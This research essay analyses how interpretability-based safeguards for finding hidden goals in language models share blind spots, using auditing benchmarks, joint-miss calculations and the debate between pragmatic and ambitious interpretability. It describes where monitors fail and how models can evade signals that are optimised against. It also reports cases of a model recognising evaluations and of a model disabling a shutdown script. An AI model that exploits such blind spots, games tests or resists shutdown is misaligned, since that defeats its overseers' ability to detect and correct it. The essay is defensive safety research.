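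Developers should worry when tools that check each other share a tendency to dismiss real causes. But the tools might have dismissed different claims, and Karvonen and colleagues don't report the overlap, so the shared tendency doesn't establish a joint miss. The claims also concern causes that anyone can test by editing a prompt, whereas a hidden goal may have no such test.

### When planted behaviours are too easy to find

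Planting a behaviour in a model can leave traces that a natural behaviour would not. For example, when researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is in the activations but not in the prompt. In the natural cases that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause of the behaviour was already in the prompt, so nothing looked out of place. A real hidden goal could resemble either the planted or the natural cases.

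In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also trained "student" models to imitate the outputs of these models.

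Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but 16.3% of the time in the students. The rate fell to 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned by comparing better and worse answers. Other interpretability tools also did worse on the students that Szablewski and colleagues tested them on. If the same models are hard for several tools, a test set without those models will leave out many of the tools' joint misses.

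Mixing unrelated data into the training does not reliably make a planted behaviour harder to detect, though researchers often do it for that purpose. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it clearly lowered the oracles' success twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The ranking of training methods also changed from one behaviour to another, so no single method reliably produces the hardest test. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways.

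### When the test set joins the foundation

If every team tunes its tools on the same planted behaviours, the test set becomes part of the shared foundation. The tools may get better at finding behaviours of that kind, and joint misses in the test may fall to zero, while the tools still share a blind spot for other kinds of behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviours. Their best example of an SAE helping came from one of those 12, a model that opposed AI regulation, where it raised the auditor's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. The six behaviours did not include favouritism towards Anthropic staff, where no activation-based tool helped. All 12 models also had the milder training against confession, the only kind on which these tools improved average success. These results could mean that the tools were fitted too closely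 to the 12 models, but the stronger training may simply hide behaviours better. Separate results for the eight behaviours not used for tuning would help to show which explanation is right.

An error in the test models can affect every tool at once. In the first version of AuditBench, 11.2% of the training pairs for the stronger method mistakenly taught the model to write a user's message. The affected models sometimes invented a user's reply and continued the conversation. The researchers noticed the error, retrained the models and repeated their experiments, but a tool tuned on the first version might have come to rely on it.

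Published explanations can cause the same problem when researchers treat them as the correct answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's explanations with those of human experts. The experts had described one component of a small model as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new examples that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The agent also seemed to have memorised the published answer to at least one task, so a tool can match the experts by repeating their mistakes.

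### What zero joint misses can prove

Suppose a developer runs its safeguards on n independent cases and finds no joint misses. If the true probability of a joint miss is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

With 100 cases the bound is 3%, and showing that joint misses occur in at most 0.5% of cases takes about 600.

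Repeated runs on one model do not count as independent cases, and neither do four models with the same behaviour. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. If the behaviours are what count, a perfect result would still allow a joint miss rate of about 19%. (The exact formula gives this figure, because 3/n is slightly too high for so few cases.)

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with a neuron in a translation model that is active whenever the model chooses a masculine word. If every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Adding more sentences of this kind wouldn't show which it represents, but a single sentence about a man who isn't a doctor could.

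In the invented example from the joint-miss formula, a developer gives the foundation a 10% chance of being unsound, and the probability that all three safeguards miss a real danger is then 5.21%. Suppose a flaw in the foundation affects only natural hidden goals, and the safeguards work normally on planted ones. The developer tests 600 planted cases, finds no joint misses and reports an upper bound of 0.5%. This result was equally likely whether or not the foundation was sound, so the chance that it is unsound is still 10%. The probability of missing the real danger is still about 5%, ten times the reported bound.

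### Exposing a shared assumption

Five cases that do depend on the doubtful assumption would be more informative than those 600. If the foundation is unsound, all three safeguards miss each such case with probability 0.512, so the chance of no joint misses in five is 0.488⁵, or about 3%. Finding no joint misses would therefore reduce the chance that the foundation is unsound from 10% to about 0.3%. This assumes the cases are independent, so they should differ in as many ways as possible.

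Researchers can build test cases for joint misses when they know a model's workings by construction. In Pando, they know which fields a rule uses, but not how the network stores the rule. They could train some models to follow the rule only in long conversations, then see whether tools developed on short ones fail together. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they chose themselves, which partly addresses the question of how features are stored.

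Writing down predictions in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away. Karvonen and colleagues' investigator had to measure each behaviour with a yes-or-no question, and could not change the question after seeing what an edit did. A company that steers a model against evaluation awareness could similarly state how much more misbehaviour it expects from that steering than from the control vectors, and what result would make it abandon its interpretation. Each safeguard team could also predict which planted behaviours its tool will miss. Joint misses that no team predicted would point to an assumption nobody had noticed.

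Controls such as the same auditor without the tool, a partly random SAE or a simple guess show how much a tool contributes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a verbalizer to explain four odd behaviours, including the replies in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues described these behaviours to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. For each behaviour, the correct cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The verbalizer was therefore not needed to think of the right cause, though it may have helped to confirm it.

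A developer can also write down the assumptions its safeguards share, with the evidence that would refute each one. Some of that evidence already exists:

| Shared assumption | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A feature keeps its meaning in other kinds of text | It stops tracking the concept when the text changes | Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature found in chats that did not carry over to web text |
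| The usual layer holds the relevant information | A tool finds a planted behaviour only at another layer | Verbalizers reading a later layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 missed the root cause of its behaviour |
| Verbalizer descriptions reveal why a model acted | They don't improve predictions of what an edited prompt will do | Karvonen and colleagues found no improvement |
| Success on planted behaviours carries over to others | Success falls when researchers plant the same behaviour differently | Szablewski and colleagues saw it fall from 41.1% to 16.3% |

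The tools can still be useful despite this evidence, which a developer can use to decide where to look first for joint misses. Someone who did not build the safeguards should choose the test cases, preferably before the company relies on the results, while errors are still easy to correct.

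## Strengthening the shared foundation or building on others

A developer that finds its safeguards miss the same dangerous cases can spend its research budget on the foundation they share or on safeguards that use other methods. In the invented example of three safeguards, about one dangerous case in 19 gets past all of them. Better tools barely lower that risk, but testing the foundation's assumptions or replacing one safeguard with an independent one cuts it almost in half. The ranking of these options changes if the developer is nearly certain that the foundation is sound, or if a strong attacker chooses the cases.

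### Three kinds of work on the foundation

Researchers who talk about deepening interpretability may mean better tools, firmer assumptions, or tests of the assumptions they already have.

A better tool relies on the same assumptions as the one it replaces. For example, a team might train a probe on ten times as many prompts. If the activations represent the concept as the team assumes, the new probe will miss fewer dangerous cases. In the joint-miss formula, this lowers p, the miss rate when the foundation is sound.

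Research can also make the assumptions more likely to be true. Suppose a team finds that a direction for deception stops representing deception in long conversations, and then develops a way to find one that still does. Safeguards that use the new direction are more likely to measure what people think they measure. This raises q, the probability that the foundation is sound.

Testing assumptions doesn't improve the safeguards, but it helps the developer decide whether to trust them. For example, the developer could try the old direction on labelled long conversations. Such a test is useful only if the developer acts on a bad result.

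Better tools and firmer assumptions can both raise a benchmark score, so they are easy to confuse. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a more accurate SAE may still miss most of the features, so greater accuracy is not necessarily progress on the foundation. A developer who raised q because of such a score would become more confident in the safeguards even though they were no safer.

### What each option achieves

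In the example, the developer is 90% confident that the foundation is sound. Each safeguard misses 10% of dangerous cases if it is and 80% if it isn't, so all three miss a case with probability 0.0521. The research options change this as follows:

- Better tools halve the 10% miss rate: 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.0513.
- Firmer assumptions raise q to 0.95: 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0266.
- Tests expose half of all unsound foundations before release, and the developer then holds the model back: 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.8³ = 0.0265.
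- An independent safeguard that misses 40% of cases replaces one of the three: 0.4 × (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.4 × 0.073 = 0.0292.

Firmer assumptions and tests lower the risk to almost the same level. Firmer assumptions do so by making the safeguards more likely to work, while tests leave the developer with a 5% chance of having to delay a model. If the developer releases the model anyway, the risk goes back to 0.0521, the same as without the tests.

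The replacement safeguard is much worse on its own than the one it replaces, which misses 17% of cases overall. Using the replacement still lowers the risk, and would do so even if it missed up to 71% of cases (0.0521 / 0.073). This supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques that fail differently, even when others fail less often.

The advantage depends on real independence. Suppose the new safeguard is a behavioural test, and the developer relies on steering to judge whether the model recognised it. If the test's miss rate rises from 40% to 70% when the foundation is unsound, the joint miss probability is

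0.9 × 0.1² × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8² × 0.7 = 0.0484,

and nearly all of the gain has gone.

Even with full independence, most of the benefit comes from the first replacement:

| Safeguards that use interpretability | Independent safeguards | Joint miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.0521 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0292 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0272 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.0640 |

A company that gave up interpretability entirely would be worse off than before, because a doubtful foundation is still useful as one of several.

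### When the ranking changes

The next table compares the options in two other situations. In the first, a strong attacker makes each interpretability safeguard miss half the attacks if the foundation is sound and all of them if it isn't. In the second, the safeguards keep their original miss rates and the developer is 99.9% confident in the foundation.

| Option | Original example | Strong attacker | 99.9% confidence |
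|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.0521 | 0.2125 | 0.0015 |
| Better tools (p halved) | 0.0513 | 0.1141 | 0.0006 |
| Firmer assumptions (chance of an unsound foundation halved) | 0.0266 | 0.1688 | 0.0013 |
| Tests that expose half of unsound foundations | 0.0265 | 0.1625 | 0.0013 |
| One independent safeguard that misses 40% | 0.0292 | 0.1300 | 0.0043 |

Better tools move from last place to first in both situations. The replacement ranks second against the attacker only if she can't raise its miss rate above 40%, and it would stop helping at 65%.

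At 99.9% confidence, the replacement nearly triples the risk, because the company has swapped a safeguard that almost certainly misses only 10% of cases for one that misses 40%. The swap stops helping once confidence passes about 98.8%. Nobody has good grounds for that much confidence in theories about hidden goals. Such confidence is easier to justify for a monitor such as the Gemini probes, which researchers can check against labels.

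The work each option requires can also reverse the order. Suppose an independent safeguard takes 5 researcher-years to build, and firmer assumptions take 20. The safeguard lowers the joint miss probability by 0.0229, or 0.0046 per researcher-year. Firmer assumptions lower it by 0.0255, or 0.0013 per researcher-year, so the safeguard is the better choice for a company acting alone. But other companies can use a published result, while each may have to build its own safeguard. If four companies benefit, the total reduction from firmer assumptions is 0.0051 per researcher-year, which makes them the better choice.

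Tests may cost little to run, but holding back a model is expensive. If the tests also wrongly fail 10% of sound foundations, the company has a 14% chance of having to hold back its model, and nearly two thirds of those delays are unnecessary. Managers who know this will be tempted to overrule the tests. If they overrule half of the warnings, the joint miss probability rises from about 0.026 to about 0.039.

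### Amodei's race and Nanda's imperfect layer

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an influential case for investing in the foundation. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including deception and power-seeking. He expected interpretability to get there within 5 to 10 years, but he thought extremely capable AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described the situation as a race and urged other companies to put more money into the field.

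His main argument is that outward behaviour is poor evidence about deception, because a deceptive model would try to behave well. This is a good reason to want access to a model's internals, but it doesn't show that the readings are reliable. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the known features covered at most about 3% of the concepts.

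Amodei also argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. In the example, this would mean waiting until the foundation is firmer. That would avoid the worst case, in which a company relies on an unsound foundation because it has nothing else.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Tools have improved since, but the three that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not help with behaviours that nobody had planted. This makes the 2027 goal look very ambitious.

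Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expects less of interpretability and argues that it is best seen as one layer in a defence-in-depth strategy, as Dung and Mai note. Such a layer adds protection even if it isn't highly reliable, provided it catches some of what other methods miss. Nanda therefore values interpretability for its decorrelated signal, meaning evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods.

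The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, described the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and filling the gaps with other techniques. The tools would then detect a given concept at a given moment about 81% of the time. If the misses were random, auditors would soon notice a goal that the model kept returning to, but repeated readings would not reveal a goal among the 10% of concepts that the tools never pick up.

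How independently a safeguard fails also depends on which other safeguards the company uses. A probe may make different mistakes from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, but the same mistakes as a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. Nanda's argument therefore supports adding a first interpretability safeguard much more than adding a third.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers instead judge their work by proxy tasks, which they can measure on today's models and which track progress towards a goal that matters for safety.

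The team's leading example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. After Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple method, despite years of research on them. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tasks with clear results.

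The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, comparing them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how few features they used. It learned little from this about whether SAEs were useful, and more from testing the prediction that probes built on a few readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority, which is how the testing option is supposed to work.

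The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, whether or not it uses activations. Researchers who do this depend less on any one foundation. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's chain of thought, it suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. After they rewrote the prompt so that shutdown clearly came first, the model always complied.

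The team acknowledges that proxy tasks have a weakness. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but fail against a model that deceives strategically.

A proxy task can also favour the wrong tool. Suppose a method that reads only text catches 60 of 100 dangerous cases. Tool A catches 65, but the text method already catches 55 of those, so together they catch 70. Tool B catches only 30, but the text method misses all of them, so together they catch 90. A ranking by average success would put tool A first. Researchers could avoid this by scoring each tool on the cases that existing safeguards miss.

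### Defences of deeper understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the older goal, arguing that people who understand why a safeguard works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. It compares the alternative to fixing software by changing settings until the problem goes away. The fix may hold for years, but nobody can predict what will break it.

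This is a strong argument for research on the foundation, because joint failures are most dangerous when they come without warning. But such understanding is still a long way off. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. The essay reports that newer work explains similar behaviours with about half a dozen much smaller parts. However, that work uses models trained from the start to be easier to understand, and it does not explain existing ones. The essay concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures the author's group can devise.

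Commenters on the essay also argued that to be sure of any answer about a model, a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes the answer wrong. But one commenter said that developers who optimise against an interpretability signal make models more likely to evade it. A developer that understood the cause of bad behaviour could correct that cause, which might be harder for a model to evade. Several commenters thought that the field benefits when OpenAI and Google DeepMind pursue different approaches.

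*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, objects to how pragmatic research selects tools. Researchers compare interpretability tools with black-box methods that need fewer resources, and they keep the tools that beat this baseline, whether or not those tools help anyone understand the model. The critique cites natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, as a tool that can fail both to beat the baseline and to improve understanding. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbalizer may describe the thought a monitor is meant to detect even when the activation doesn't contain it.

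I think this critique is right that beating a baseline is a poor measure of understanding, but abandoning baselines would be worse.

Without baselines, researchers would not have learned that partly random SAEs score nearly as well as trained ones. The pragmatic team wants reverse-engineering to be one approach among many, and agrees that some researchers should keep pursuing basic science. If Cammarata is right that neurons are already mostly clean, ambitious reverse-engineering will take less effort than either side assumed in 2025.

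### Which technique counts as the alternative

Dung and Mai count interpretability among the techniques worth supporting, because it fails in different conditions from the others. This is compatible with the concern about interpretability as a shared foundation, because the benefit depends on which safeguards a company already has. Interpretability adds variety if the company relies on training with human feedback, but more of it adds little if monitoring, auditing and evaluation already use activations. In that case, strict access limits might be more useful.

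Dung and Mai also point out that debate and iterated amplification assume a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. A company therefore can't simply add these techniques to an existing model. But it can keep an unused method in reserve in case conditions change, so it has a reason to fund research it has no immediate plan to use.

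Dividing a budget among types of safeguard does not guarantee that the safeguards rest on different research foundations. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) collects research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It uses a defence-in-depth model and divides the priorities into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. These categories describe when people use a safeguard, so an audit before release and a monitor after it would fall into different categories even if both used the same sparse autoencoder (SAE).

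### Two-legged safety arguments

A developer's argument for releasing a model can have shared weaknesses, just as safeguards can. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that a model won't enable serious cyberattacks. The argument works only if each of its claims is true. With ten independent claims at 95% confidence each, confidence in the conclusion would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The paper suggests that several diverse arguments for the same claim might give more confidence in it.

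Safety engineers use the term "multi-legged argument" for a combination of different arguments, or legs, that support the same claim. Bloomfield and Littlewood borrowed the idea from the use of diverse software versions (*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*). Littlewood and Wright (2007) then calculated how much a second leg increases confidence in the claim (*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*).

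Their example is a safety system that should fail less than once in every 1,000 times people need it. One leg of the argument is testing, in which engineers run the system and use an oracle, a procedure for judging whether each output is correct. The other leg is verification, a logical proof that the system meets its specification. The legs look very different, but an engineer who misunderstood the specification could easily build a faulty oracle too, so doubt about one leg increases doubt about the other.

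In one reasonably plausible case, adding a second leg reduced the doubt to a third of its original level. That is useful, but if the two legs had been independent and each had left 10% doubt, the second would have reduced it to a tenth. Littlewood and Wright warn against assuming such independence.

They also found that a second leg can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. An invented AI example shows how. A developer tests a model for deception and finds none. There is an 80% chance that its definition of deception is good, in which case the model is safe with probability 99%. There is a 20% chance that the definition is too narrow, in which case the model is safe with probability 70%. Overall confidence is

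0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 93.2%.

Auditors then search the activations using the same definition and find nothing suspicious. If the definition is too narrow, this result was certain. If the definition is good, it happens for a tenth of unsafe models and only half of safe ones, because a thorough search usually turns up something that needs explaining. The clean result therefore raises the chance that the definition is too narrow, and that both legs were aimed at the wrong thing, from 20% to 34%. Confidence in the model falls to 89.8%.

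Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems. They also raise the research question of whether a fixed budget is better spent on two legs or on one larger test. In the deception example, if the definition is too narrow, a larger search using the same definition would not help, and the money would be better spent on having someone write a new definition without seeing the old one.

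### When a second report from the same tool is better

Evidence from varied sources doesn't always confirm a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence from one source, though most scientists assume it does. Bovens and Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, using a model in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives answers at random, and nobody knows which.

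Let t be the probability that a tool is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable tool gives a particular report. After one such report, a second from a different tool confirms more than a second from the same tool if

2 × (1 − t) × (1 − a) < 1.

If the left side is greater than 1, the same tool is better.

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, each tool has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable tool raises an alarm 10% of the time. The left side is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.26. One alarm raises the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 37%. A second alarm raises it to 76% if it comes from a different tool, and to 83% if it comes from the same tool. An unreliable tool would rarely raise two alarms in a row, so the repetition is evidence that the tool is reliable.

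For all-clears, the result is reversed. The same unreliable tool gives an all-clear 90% of the time, so the left side is 2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14. One all-clear lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 7.0%. A second all-clear from the same test lowers it only to 6.8%, while one from a different tool lowers it to 4.9%.

This difference matters because developers release AI models based on all-clears. If unreliable tools usually find nothing, variety is better in this model no matter how much the developer trusts its tools. The surprising result mainly helps an auditor who gets an alarm and wants to know whether to take it seriously.

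Philosophers have questioned the assumption that unreliable instruments give random results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, treated them as systematically biased and found that varied evidence then regained its advantage over completely dependent evidence. Systematic bias fits interpretability better, because a mislabelled direction gives the same wrong result every time. In the all-clear example, repeating the test with a biased tool would leave the chance of a hidden goal unchanged at 7.0%.

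More independence between sources does not always give stronger confirmation, as Claveau found in a model that allowed partial independence. Claveau and Grenier note that this happened only when the sources were very likely to be unreliable. Their own model, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2017), produced such cases whatever the chance of unreliability. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* adds random errors to reliable instruments and makes the bias of unreliable ones less rigid. Variety then fails to strengthen confirmation in considerably fewer situations than in the earlier models. A developer should therefore expect a different method to be more informative than a repeated one, but should check whether this holds for its particular report.

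### What spreading the effort costs

Every new method needs its own researchers, test cases and maintenance. Suppose twelve researchers can build an independent safeguard that misses 40% of cases. If they split into three teams of four and build three different safeguards, each could miss at most 74% of cases for the three together to match the single one, because 0.74³ is about 0.4. Teams too small to validate their work may build safeguards that miss more than that. The three safeguards would also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, together they would flag about 3%.

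Adding a weak safeguard can make a company less careful. An independent fourth safeguard that misses 70% of cases would lower the joint miss probability in the example from 0.0521 to 0.0365. But if the company then felt safe enough to give the model more access, and the number of dangerous cases rose by more than 43%, more of those cases would get through than before. The danger is greater if the company also overestimates the new safeguard's independence.

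Spreading the effort also gives up some of the gains from a better foundation. Suppose a research result lowers the share of cases that each interpretability safeguard misses when the foundation is unsound from 80% to 60%. With three interpretability safeguards, the joint miss probability falls from 0.0521 to 0.0225, a reduction of 57%. If the company has already replaced one of them with the independent safeguard that misses 40%, the probability falls from 0.0292 to 0.0180, a reduction of 38%. The mixed set is still safer both before and after the improvement.

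This last cost is therefore a reason to keep funding the foundation, but not to avoid alternatives. The other two costs are more serious because a company can spend years on several methods and end up with none that works well.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Better tools deserve priority where people can check the answers directly, as when experts label cyberattack prompts, or where the main threat is a skilled attacker searching for weaknesses. They are a poor choice where the only sign of success is a score that would be the same if the foundation were unsound.

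Strengthening the shared assumptions is the better investment if the work can finish before developers have to rely on it and several companies will use the result. A government or a group of companies has more reason to pay for this work than a single developer with a release planned in three months.

Tests are most valuable when an assumption makes a clear prediction that people can check without using the tool. The developer must also be willing to delay a release. It would help to give that decision to someone who wouldn't lose money from a delay, and to agree in advance on which test result would trigger one.

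An independent safeguard is the best choice for a company whose existing safeguards all use interpretability and which can't wait for better theory. The company needs evidence that the new safeguard catches cases the others miss, and the new safeguard's miss rate must not rise much when the foundation is unsound. A company that can do both should also test the assumptions, which would lower the joint miss probability in the example from 0.0292 to 0.0164.

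With two independent safeguards and one that uses interpretability, better tools would lower the joint miss probability from 0.0272 to 0.0200, and tests would lower it to 0.0208. Better tools are therefore slightly more effective than tests for this more varied set, although they were almost useless when all three safeguards shared the foundation.
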